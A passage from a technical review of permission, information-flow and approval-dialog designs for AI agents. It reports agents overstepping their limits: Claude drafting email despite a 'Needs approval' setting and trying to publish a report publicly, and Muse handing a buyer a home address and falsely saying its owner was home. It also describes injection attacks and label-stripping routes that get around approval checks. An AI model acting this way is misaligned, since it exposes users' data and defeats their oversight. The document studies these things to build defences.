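| Put the date on a different form for the clinic | Needs a new release | Needs a new approval | Sends it |
| Send the date to a pharmacy | Needs a new release, or refuses if the pharmacy is unregistered | Needs a new approval within a mandate | Asks Alex |
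| Send the clinic an insurance number | Needs a new release | Needs a new approval | Asks Alex |

If Alex renews a prescription every month, he would answer twelve questions a year with Agent libOS and one with GAAP. More questions make confirmation fatigue more likely, so an exact approval that Alex gives without reading may protect him less than a broader one he considers carefully.

APPA could avoid the repeated questions by letting a rule approve every form that sends this date to this clinic. Each form would still get its own approval, but no person would review the form. In practice this is close to a standing permission, although the log would record every use, and the rule could be narrower than a GAAP permission, which is defined by an item and a recipient.

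A stored pair doesn't record why the user agreed. If Alex allows the clinic to have his date of birth for one appointment, the permission remains after he changes clinics unless he revokes it. It may also cover more than he expected. If the annotation identifies the clinic by its web domain, the agent could put his date of birth in a public review on the clinic's website. GAAP doesn't try to prevent injected text from changing what an agent does with permitted data, so an attacker could cause this.

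Permissions for files carry a similar risk. GAAP identifies a file by its path, so an approval to share "feedback.txt" would seem to still apply after the user has added confidential comments to it. In Agent libOS, the new version of the file would need a new release.

It is unclear how much one approval covers in FlowSeal. According to the paper, consent applies to particular records, but it also moves the recipient to the trusted list, and FlowSeal always permits messages to trusted recipients. Taken literally, this would let Emily receive all of Mark's records after he agreed to share one. FlowSeal also stores a list of permitted recipients for each record, which suggests that the researchers intended an approval to cover only the records the user agreed to share.

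A designer can limit a standing permission by giving it a purpose, an expiry date or a maximum number of uses. Stanley and colleagues mention deleting permissions that haven't been used recently, though only to save storage. Deleting them would also remove Alex's approval for the old clinic, so he would have to answer an extra question if he returned.

A system can also combine the two kinds of approval. Agent libOS lets a user permanently allow some actions, such as using an email tool, while requiring a one-shot release for each sensitive message. Data could be handled the same way, so that a user gives standing permission to share an address that a shop needs every week but exact approval each time medical records are shared.

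### Why none of them limits the total

If the user approved each step, all three systems would allow the credit card example from the first section, because none of them would add up the four releases. In GAAP, a single permission for the card number would cover all sixteen digits.

Agent libOS has budgets for resources such as tool calls, tokens and bytes sent. A byte limit also caps leakage, but very loosely. A limit of 1,000 bytes would allow up to 8,000 bits to leak, more than 500 times the information in a date of birth.

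APPA's policies can limit the number of releases. In one Bench-Corp task, the agent may email a release code once, and APPA has to block a second copy to an archive address. A similar rule could stop a shop from receiving a second set of four card digits. But APPA counts only actions that the tool reports as successful. If an email arrives but the confirmation gets lost, APPA doesn't count it, and the agent may be able to send another. Agent libOS avoids this problem by counting a release as used when its outcome is unknown.

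GAAP comes closest to keeping the records a leakage budget needs. Its disclosure log covers all tasks and records which item went to which recipient, and with what content. If each entry also included the number of bits leaked, the log could track total leakage against a budget. GAAP uses the log only to label returning data and to let users review past disclosures.

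## RTBAS, FIDES and planning to ask the user less often

GAAP asks fewer questions by storing the user's answers, but this makes each approval broader. An agent can also ask less often, without loosening the flow rules, by avoiding the label conflicts that lead to questions. For example, Alex's agent could have replied to Marco without asking Alex if it hadn't read Priya's email first.

The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses "controlled continuation" to mean ways to finish a task after a flow rule has blocked the agent's current route. RTBAS, FIDES and a later planner, Prudentia, mostly try to take a permitted route from the start.

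### Blanking out irrelevant text in RTBAS

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, describe the system that Xie and Li later compared with OCELOT. They wanted an alternative to OpenAI's custom GPTs, which required users to confirm every tool call. RTBAS works as follows:

1. Before the model chooses its next tool call, a screener goes through the conversation so far and picks out the passages that are relevant to that call.
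2. RTBAS combines the labels of those passages.
3. It blanks out every passage that the combined label doesn't cover.
4. The model reads what is left and proposes a tool call.
5. RTBAS compares the combined label with the tool's policy. It makes the call if the policy permits it and otherwise asks the user.

For a reply that only proposes a time to meet, the screener should pick Marco's email and leave out Priya's. The combined label is then {Alex, Marco}. Marco may not read Priya's email, so RTBAS blanks it out, and the reply satisfies the confidentiality rule without RTBAS having to ask Alex. If Alex wants the sales figures in the reply, the screener should pick both emails. The label then shrinks to {Alex}, and RTBAS asks Alex to confirm.

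Without the blanking, the system would have to assume that both emails influenced the reply, which is how label creep starts. A passage that the model never receives can't influence its output, so the less restrictive label is justified even if the screener chose badly. If the screener leaves out a passage that the task needs, the model may fail. If it picks too many, the label becomes too strict and the system asks the user an unnecessary question. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the screener's mistakes can't compromise security. However, the screener reads the whole conversation, so its choice of passages can depend on a secret, and the agent's later actions may reveal something about that choice.

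Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a language model that judges which passages matter. The other is a neural network that uses attention scores from a small open model. These scores indicate how strongly each part of a model's input affects its output. The network classified 81% of its test data correctly. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, either screener roughly doubled the agent's running time and cost.

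### How often RTBAS asks, and what it misses

To measure accidental leaks, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks that involve payments, flight bookings and online shopping. The conversation may already contain private data, such as a passport number, when a task begins. They labelled by hand which tool calls would disclose private data and therefore required asking the user.

The table gives their error rates as numbers of tasks. The last two columns show how many tasks the agent completed if the user refused or approved every request.

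| System | Tasks with an unnecessary question | Tasks with a missing question | Completed if the user refuses | Completed if the user approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all private data, never ask | 0 | 19 | 35% | 35% |
| Ask every time | 11 | 0 | 0% | 83% or 91% |
| RTBAS with judge | 3 | 4 | 40% | 83% |
| RTBAS with attention scores | 6 | 4 | 43% | 75% |

Compared with a system that always asks the user, RTBAS with the judge reduced the number of tasks with unnecessary questions from 11 to 3. With user approvals, it completed about as many tasks, or slightly fewer.

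RTBAS can fail to ask the user a question without leaking data. If it wrongly treats a credit card number as irrelevant, it hides the number and continues without asking, so the number stays private but the booking probably fails. The screener can also affect what the user learns from a question, because RTBAS can list the kinds of private data a call would disclose. The judge produced exactly the right list 70% of the time, and the attention scores did so 57% of the time.

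Zhong and colleagues also ran RTBAS on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. This test had no simulated user, so RTBAS skipped every call it would normally have asked the user to confirm. It stopped all attacks that broke its policy. One workspace attack did not break the policy because the injected text was in material labelled as written by the user.

Under attack, task completion fell by less than 1% with the judge and by 3% with attention scores, compared with no defence. Without attacks, it fell by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with attention scores. Completion rates were much lower on the Slack tasks, at 22% and 33%, because many of them tell the agent to read an untrusted website and act on what it finds. Zhong and colleagues consider such tasks unsafe without confirmation, so a real user would have been asked to confirm them.

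### Keeping the context clean in FIDES

RTBAS lets text into the conversation and blanks it out later, whereas FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, can keep it out from the beginning. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for its permitted readers. It also keeps both labels for the agent's context, meaning everything the main model has read so far.

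Suppose the context is trusted and public when the agent reads Marco's email, which is untrusted and which only Alex and Marco may read. The context then becomes untrusted and restricted to those two readers. If the agent next tries to cancel a meeting, FIDES blocks the call because consequential actions require a trusted context.

FIDES avoids this by checking each tool result before the model reads it. If a value would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores it as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass this name to another tool, much as an agent in SecureClaw passes a handle. FIDES hides only such values, so the model can still read the trusted parts of the same result.

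If a task requires understanding the hidden text, the main model can send a question and the variable to an isolated model, which has no tools. FIDES stores the answer as another variable. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that must check three emails for a meeting request and, if it finds one, add the meeting to a calendar:

1. The agent fetches the emails, which FIDES stores as a variable.
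2. It asks the isolated model whether there is a meeting request and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. It reads this answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the isolated model to extract the meeting's details into a new variable.
5. It passes that variable to the calendar tool.

The main model has read one bit derived from untrusted text, so strictly speaking its context is no longer clean. FIDES therefore adds the type of the answer to the label, so that a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer where it would reject free text. A single bit is unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions. The main model can then add the meeting without asking the user. If the main model had read the emails directly, FIDES would have blocked the calendar call or asked for approval.

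The same restriction limits how much confidential data each answer can reveal. But FIDES doesn't add up the bits from successive answers, and 16 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a date of birth.

### FIDES's results on different types of task

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks into three types. In some, the agent only has to pass hidden values from one tool to another. Others also require the isolated model, for example to summarize an email. In the rest, the agent can't choose its next action without learning something about the hidden data.

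The table shows the share of each type in AgentDojo's four areas and the completion rates with OpenAI's o1 model. The basic agent has the same policy checks as FIDES but can't hide anything. The checks blocked forbidden calls by both agents, and neither agent could ask a user.

| Area | Pass values only | Isolated model needed | Next action depends on hidden data | Basic agent | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
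| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% | 17.1% | 54.3% |

Under these policies, an ideal model could use FIDES to complete every task of the first two types. Those types make up 56.2% of the banking tasks and 57.1% of the Slack tasks, almost exactly the shares that FIDES completed. Most of the remaining tasks in these areas probably require asking the user. In the workspace and travel areas, the first two types make up at least 90% of the tasks, so most failures there came from the model's difficulty using variables. The basic agent did better on travel because the policy permits many travel actions even after the agent has read untrusted text.

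These comparisons are approximate because AgentDojo sometimes counts a lucky guess as a success. In some travel tasks, for instance, the agent recommended the right hotel without seeing any ratings.

No real attack succeeded once Costa and colleagues switched on the policy checks. However, their test version decided which values to hide based on whether they were untrusted, not whether they were confidential, and it didn't use restricted answer types. The results show that hiding values reduces the number of calls blocked after prompt injection becomes possible, but not how many confidentiality questions to the user it would avoid.

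### Two measures of autonomy

An agent that blocks forbidden calls will usually complete fewer tasks than one with no checks. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that this comparison leaves out the user's work in approving actions. Deployed agents often ask for approval before every consequential action. GitHub's coding assistant in Visual Studio Code, for example, reads files without asking but needs approval for other tool calls.

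Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, propose two measures. The first is the intervention load, which is the number of calls that break the policy, added up over all successfully completed tasks:

load = Σ (policy-breaking calls in task i), over completed tasks i

Each such call stands for one request that a person would have to approve. The second measure is the task completion rate with at most k interventions per task:

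TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k interventions) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes without user approval, and TCR@∞ is the share it completes with unlimited approvals. With GPT-5, FIDES's TCR@0 is 57.1%, while the basic agent's is only 35.1% if it needs approval for each consequential call. Earlier studies often compared the TCR@0 of a secure agent with the TCR@∞ of an undefended one. The basic agent's TCR@∞ is 72.3%, so that comparison makes security seem to lower task completion by 15 percentage points.

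The load leaves out approvals requested during failed tasks, so an agent that fails every task has a load of zero. Kolluri and colleagues observed that in most failures the agent kept trying calls that broke the policy. A real user would have received approval requests for some of those calls before giving up, so the load understates how often the agent would interrupt the user.

### A planner that takes the rules into account

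FIDES's main model doesn't know which policy applies to each tool. It may open a hidden email out of convenience and only later find that its next call needs approval. Prudentia, the planner by Kolluri and colleagues, adds three things to FIDES:

- **Knowledge of the rules.** Each tool's description states its policy, and the model keeps track of its own context label.
- **A planning step.** Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why this is necessary and list the tool calls it intends to make afterwards.
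- **A choice of question.** If the model must read untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse the text. It can also read the text without endorsement and ask for approval of later calls that break the policy.

Whether an agent should ask for endorsement depends on what it has to do next. In one AgentDojo task, a user wants to know about the day's appointments and needs a password reset link from an email. Prudentia determined that it would make no consequential calls after reading the appointment descriptions and the email, so it read both without endorsement and completed the task without asking the user anything.

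Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users declassify data in the same way, by lowering its confidentiality label once for all later calls. They reasoned that whether private data may be sent out depends on the situation. Prudentia therefore prompts the user about each call that breaks the confidentiality rule, as APPA does.

### The same request with three agents

An extended version of one of Costa and colleagues' examples illustrates the difference. Alex asks an agent to summarize his three latest emails, send the summary to Priya and cancel his three o'clock meeting. The emails come from untrusted senders, and Priya isn't allowed to read all of them.

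| Step | Asks before every call | Asks on a label conflict | Plans around the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the emails | Question 1 | No question | No question; FIDES hides the text |
| Send the summary | Question 2 | Question 1 | No question; an isolated model writes it |
| Cancel the meeting | Question 3 | Question 2 | No question |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The agent in the middle column reads the emails directly, which makes its context untrusted. Its message then conflicts with the labels, and so does the cancellation, even though it is unrelated to the emails. The agent could have avoided the second question by cancelling the meeting first. The policy in Kolluri and colleagues' tests allows a message if its recipients are permitted readers or if the agent decided to send it in a trusted context. The planning agent's message meets the second condition because its context stays trusted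 throughout.

An agent can't complete some requests without asking the user a question. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an untrusted email lists ten jobs, each of which requires a consequential call. An agent that asks before every call would ask 11 questions, including one about reading the email. An agent that asks only when there is a conflict would ask 10. Prudentia can ask the user once, to endorse the email, and then do all ten jobs.

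### Interventions saved on AgentDojo and WASP

Kolluri and colleagues ran four agents on AgentDojo, five times each. The basic agent needs approval for every consequential call, but adding labels limits this to calls that break the policy. The table shows the results with GPT-5.

| Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals | Completed with at most one | Intervention load |
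|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 63.2% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 72.3% | 43.4% | 66.2% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 79.5% | 7.3 |

Prudentia needed 45 fewer interventions than the basic agent and completed more tasks. It averaged about one intervention for every 11 completed tasks, while the basic agent averaged about three for every four tasks completed. Adding labels alone reduced the number of interventions by 12 without changing what the agent did.

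Prudentia's advantage over FIDES depends on the model. With o4-mini, Prudentia's load was 19.2, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% vs. 75.7%). With o3-mini, its load was only a little lower (16.4 vs. 18.8), but it completed more tasks (69.8% vs. 64.3%). With GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES (42.5% vs. 50.3%) and had a load three times as high. Planning around the labels seems to need a model that reasons well.

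The extra planning also makes each task more expensive because it adds turns. With GPT-4o, a workspace task cost an average of 1.0 cent for the basic agent with labels and 3.9 cents for Prudentia. Kolluri and colleagues haven't tried to reduce this cost.

Their other benchmark, WASP, tests agents that use copies of GitLab and Reddit. Each of its 84 cases combines an attack with one of two harmless tasks, posting a comment or upvoting a post. The ranges in the table cover four models.

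| | GitLab, basic | GitLab, Prudentia | Reddit, basic | Reddit, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average interventions | 2.9–3.7 | 0 | 1.0–1.7 | 0 |
| Tasks completed | 62.5–72.9% | 72.9–85.4% | 25.0–47.2% | 50.0–63.9% |
| Attacks that diverted the agent | 14.6–29.2% | 0% | 36.1–61.1% | 0% |

Prudentia could do these tasks without opening untrusted text, because an agent can upvote a post without reading it. The WASP results therefore show that the planner can avoid asking the user any questions on simple tasks, but they don't show how it handles harder tasks on the web.

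*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on harder web tasks. It hides both untrusted and confidential parts of a web page. On a shopping site, for example, it replaces a customer review and the last digits of a saved card with variables. If the agent opens the card variable, only the user and the shop remain permitted readers of its context, and the agent must ask the user before sending data anywhere else.

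Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites with 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites. Across five models, SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the tasks and stopped every attack. They also made two competing defences ask for approval wherever they needed it to match SPIDES's guarantees. When at most eight approvals were allowed, SPIDES completed more tasks than either competitor on every model.

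### What fewer questions can miss

Asking the user less often risks omitting a question that could have stopped a leak. In the example with three agents, the planning agent sends Priya a summary of emails she may not be allowed to read, without showing it to Alex first. Alex asked for the message, but he may not have known what the emails contained.

An attacker can also influence the summary. Suppose Alex had asked the agent to send it to Marco, who wrote one of the three emails. Marco could have hidden an instruction in his email telling the model to quote the sales figures in full. The main model wouldn't read the instruction, but the isolated model would, and its output would go straight to Marco. The policies in FIDES's tests check whether an untrusted context led to the call, but not the integrity of the message's text. They therefore protect the decision to send but not the content,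 whereas Zdancewic and Myers's robust declassification requires protecting both.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that injected text can corrupt a summary and say that a stricter policy could also require the content to be trusted. That policy would stop Marco's attack, but the agent would again have to ask the user about ordinary summaries of untrusted emails. They consider noninterference too restrictive, so they also accept that an observer may learn something from which tools an agent calls, as with the email to a lawyer about a penalty clause.

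Zhong and colleagues rely on blanking to contain the screener's errors, but this works only for data with correct labels. RTBAS treats a passage without a label as public and trusted, so it neither hides the passage nor asks the user about it. SPIDES makes the same assumption about unlabelled parts of a trusted website. If a shop forgets to label a saved card number, the agent can read it and send it elsewhere without asking.

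Badly designed tools can also remove a label. Zhong and colleagues describe a pair of tools in which one sends private messages and the other returns sent messages as public data. An agent could send a private message to its own user, read it back and pass it on freely. A planner that looks for ways to avoid asking the user might find this route, and the label checks would allow it. Zhong and colleagues leave it to developers to make sure tools preserve labels.

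Kolluri and colleagues reply that code, not the model, controls when Prudentia must ask, so an attacker can't prevent the question by manipulating the model. They also argue that fewer questions may reduce confirmation fatigue. But they claim only that label checks can replace approvals meant to stop attacks. A user may still need to catch the model's own errors, such as sending the wrong attachment.

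Their measurements can't show whether people would catch more leaks if they were asked fewer questions. They counted interventions in runs without attacks and assumed the user would approve each one. For attacks, they assumed the user would notice and refuse. Endorsement depends heavily on the user noticing. If an attacker has added an eleventh job to the list of ten and Alex endorses the email without noticing, the agent can carry out that job without asking again.

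A system can also never ask the user. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that writes its whole plan before calling any tool. The system rejects plans that break its flow rules and gives the planner no reason, so the planner can't keep revising an unsafe plan until it passes. With the flow rules on, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Many of the lost tasks required acting on outside data, which a user could have approved.

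A designer can instead keep only the questions that matter for confidentiality. Costa and colleagues' policy for adding participants to a calendar event requires both a trusted context and permitted readers. If the same rule applied to messages, the planning agent in the example would ask Alex only whether Priya may receive the summary. It could still cancel the meeting without asking.

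## What users can judge in an approval dialog

When Alex's agent asks to send Priya the summary of his emails, his answer protects the other senders only if he can tell what the summary reveals and where it will go. The dialog may describe the message wrongly, or Alex may approve the message without reading or understanding an accurate description.

### When the agent describes its own action

Many coding agents ask for approval before running a consequential command, and the agent itself writes the summary the user reads. As Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, an attacker who controls the agent also controls this summary. A compromised agent can describe one action and perform another, and even a careful user can't tell.

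Weng calls the missing property Consent Integrity. It has four conditions:

- A trusted mediator, meaning a program outside the agent, generates the description from the real action.
- The description includes every fact that matters for security, such as a network destination or a permanent deletion.
- The agent can't draw over the dialog or answer it.
- The approval covers only the exact action the user reviewed, as in Agent libOS.

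The idea comes from digital signatures, where the text on the screen must match the document the user signs. An agent's actions are harder to display, because a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) may run a script whose effect depends on other files, and no program can work out the effect of every command. Weng therefore settles for a weaker guarantee. If the mediator can't classify an action, it must label the action "uninspectable" and never present it as safe.

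### Silent passes and excess prompts

Weng's mediator handles a command as follows:

1. It removes padding and decodes any disguised parts.
2. It looks for dangers, such as reading passwords or sending data over the network. If the command runs a local script, the mediator reads the script too.
3. If it finds a danger, it shows the user the danger and the actual command. The agent's own explanation appears only as untrusted text.
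4. If it can't tell what the command does, it labels the command uninspectable and asks the user.
5. Otherwise, it runs the command without asking. Only programs on a trust list can get this far.

Weng tested a prototype on two public collections that others had compiled. One lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and the other gives examples of normal use.

| Outcome | 1,330 abusive commands | 28,798 normal commands |
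|---|---|---|
| Asks and names a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Asks and labels the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Runs without asking | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The trust list causes both the silent passes and the excess prompts. Every abusive command that ran without a prompt used a program on the list. Most normal commands (83.4%) were uninspectable only because their program wasn't on it. Removing a program from the list ends its silent passes, but the mediator then prompts whenever an honest user runs that program. Adding a program has the opposite effect.

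Better analysis can improve the trade-off slightly. When Weng extended the mediator to recognize more dangerous actions, such as writing to system files, silent passes fell from 15.0% to 10.0%. Weng concludes that a mediator that examines only commands can't eliminate the trade-off.

The "uninspectable" label also gives the user little useful information, because it was more common on normal commands than on abusive ones. Someone who sees it all day will probably learn to ignore it. A named danger is more informative, since it was over three times as common on abusive commands as on normal ones. The 87.0% may overstate the burden on a typical developer, because the collection gives rare programs as much weight as everyday ones.

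The prototype assumes the agent can't bypass the mediator or tamper with the dialog. Weng leaves whether people understand the descriptions to future research. For declassification, the mediator would also need labels, because it can report that a command sends a file to a website but not that the file contains Alex's date of birth.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Confirmation fatigue was a concern before AI agents existed. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues studied how people responded to the permission lists that Android phones used to show before installing an app. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites that study as evidence that few users paid attention to the lists or understood them.

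Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

However, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 97% of them, close to the 100% approved by a user who reads nothing. The comparison with plans doesn't prove it either, since people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

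To measure attention, researchers need requests that they know a user should refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This result is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, and some refusals of the dangerous command may have been due to chance. Testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may also have been less careful from the start. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

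Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. A system that turns repeated approvals into a standing permission could therefore be relying on approvals that users gave out of haste rather than trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command that ran a script but not what the script would do.

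### People who refuse selectively

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people who don't work in software were more discriminating. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts named the data, recipient or amount in plain language.

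Participants who had to approve every action allowed 94.1% of the required actions and blocked 59.6% of the others. They therefore approved most requests overall, but they clearly paid attention to what each one involved. Their decisions also varied with the action:

| Action beyond the task | Approved when asked about every action |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
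| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% |

Not all of these approvals were mistakes, since someone may be happy for the assistant to call the airport unasked. A fifth of participants allowed the public post, which is the clearest case of a release to outsiders.

Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. Setting rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only 39.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. When asked about such an action, they approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked about every action.

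Part of that gap could arise because "never" rules had already blocked some actions for the most cautious participants, but that doesn't explain why the group blocked less in total. Yan's result is a reason for caution about planners such as Prudentia, whose designers hope that fewer questions will get more careful answers. But the study lasted only about 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens after weeks of prompts.

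Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the plain wording. For example, more than a third of the actions in Yan's study went beyond the task, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones.

### When deployed agents ask

ChatGPT's agent mode can fill in web forms and use data from a user's email. OpenAI's help page lists confirmations for "high-impact actions" and a "watch mode" in which the user must supervise the agent on certain sites. The company also warns that these measures don't remove all risk.

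In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions for the browser in ChatGPT's agent mode or to approve or deny its actions, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. In ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked before every action that had a permission setting. Their findings and OpenAI's account of agent mode could both be correct if OpenAI doesn't count opening a mailbox as high-impact.

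The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking when "Needs approval" was selected, apparently because a model had inferred permission from the user's request. A draft discloses nothing to outsiders, but a user who chose that setting would expect to be asked first.

Claude Code now asks users for approval much less often. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each tool call, and the user sees no prompt if the call passes. If the classifier blocks a call, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

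The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who still wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier also has rules about where sensitive data may go. In one case at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, so Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user had to decide what to do next.

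This arrangement requires less attention from the user, but releases depend on a model's judgment, as they do in FlowSeal. Auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Weng also cites an earlier independent test in which auto mode missed a substantial share of risky actions, especially when the limits of the user's request were unclear.

An agent can also fail to ask about an obviously personal detail. Meta launched its assistant Muse in September 2026 with a separate system, Sentinel, that decides whether to allow each action, block it or ask the user to approve it, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse is supposed to ask before sensitive actions such as sending mail or buying something, according to Gear Live (2026).

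Later that month, Matt Robb let Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, reports that Muse accepted an offer and gave the buyer Robb's home address without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him claiming that Robb was there.

A buyer who collects a keyboard needs an address, so Robb might have approved the same release for a time when he was at home, but he never had the chance to decide. A rule based only on the type of action can miss such a release, because an ordinary chat message can contain a home address.

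### What to put in the dialog

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a dialog matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Injected text makes the agent save the raw invoice rows in a file called report.csv, and the agent then requests approval to send this file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

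Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four dialogs. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| Dialog | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
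| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last dialog quotes the user's instructions and adds a sentence about the combined effect. In the example, the user reads that report.csv contains material from the raw invoice rows and that approving the request would send the file to the auditor. The dialog doesn't label the request a violation, so the user still has to compare the request with the instructions.

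Most of the improvement came from providing more facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. The adjusted reduction relative to the full log was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Stating the consequence made no difference for violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either dialog.

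Even with the best dialog, participants approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, although unsafe requests were far more common than they would normally be. Participants also took twice as long to answer this dialog as the short description, so answering GAAP's 39 prompts would take about 22 minutes instead of 11.

The participants saw correct statements. In a separate test, the monitor that would produce the statements flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Hossain and colleagues haven't tested whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

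A dialog for releasing personal data could include five things.

Alex needs to see the exact text that will be sent, including attachments. A file's origin alone isn't enough, because even a correct list of totals comes from the raw invoices. If the dialog showed the origin next to the content, he could check whether the file contains only totals.

The dialog should identify the recipient by the real destination, not by a name the agent supplies. Sometimes the destination itself contains the data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* explains that an attacker can trick a model into requesting a web address that contains private information, such as an email address. A dialog that showed only "Open this page?" would hide the fact that opening the page releases that information.

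The agent's explanation of why it wants to send the data may come from an attacker. Quoting Alex's original request is safer because trusted code can copy it without using the model. Alex can then judge whether sending his date of birth to a clinic is related to what he asked for.

A dialog could offer a less revealing alternative, such as sending the year of birth instead of the full date. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some software for building agents that lets users edit a request as well as approve or reject it. Participants in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues could only approve or refuse, so the results don't show how often people would choose to edit. Alex may also not know whether the year is enough for the clinic.

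**Remaining budget.** This could warn Alex that a release will limit what the agent can send later, but only if he understands the figure.

### Would people understand a leakage figure?

The experiments by Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues didn't show participants any leakage figures, so they provide no evidence on whether people can use such figures. To illustrate the difficulties, suppose a shop already has Alex's day and month of birth, and the agent wants to send it the year. The table shows how a dialog might describe the year's leakage.

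| Format | What the dialog might show | Possible misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | "This uses 6.6 bits. 3.4 bits remain." | Alex may not realize that each bit can double the chance of a correct guess. |
| Factor | "This makes a correct guess up to 100 times as likely." | The factor doesn't show how likely the guess was before. |
| Probability | "The shop's chance of guessing your full date of birth will be 1 in 365." | The figure is wrong because it ignores what the shop already has. |
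| Plain description | "The shop has your birthday. With the year, it will have your full date of birth." | Alex may not know what else the shop could do with the date. |

Users would probably understand a probability more easily than a number of bits, and ADLER's budgets can be converted into one. But trusted code often lacks the information to calculate the probability correctly. In the example, disclosing the year raises the shop's chance of guessing the full date from 1 in 100 to certainty.

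None of the numerical formats shows how sensitive the information is. Revealing whether Alex is over 18 can use one bit, and so can revealing the result of his medical test. A low number might encourage him to approve a harmful release.

The plain description avoids most of these problems. A system could generate it from a record of earlier releases, such as GAAP's disclosure log, though that record would miss anything Alex told the shop himself. Trusted code can still count the bits and enforce the limit without showing him the numbers. He needs to understand the limit mainly when he chooses it or when the system requests his approval to exceed it.

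Researchers could test the formats by giving people a series of requests in which one release, such as the last four digits of a card number, completes a secret. They could then compare how often people refuse that release with how often they refuse harmless ones.
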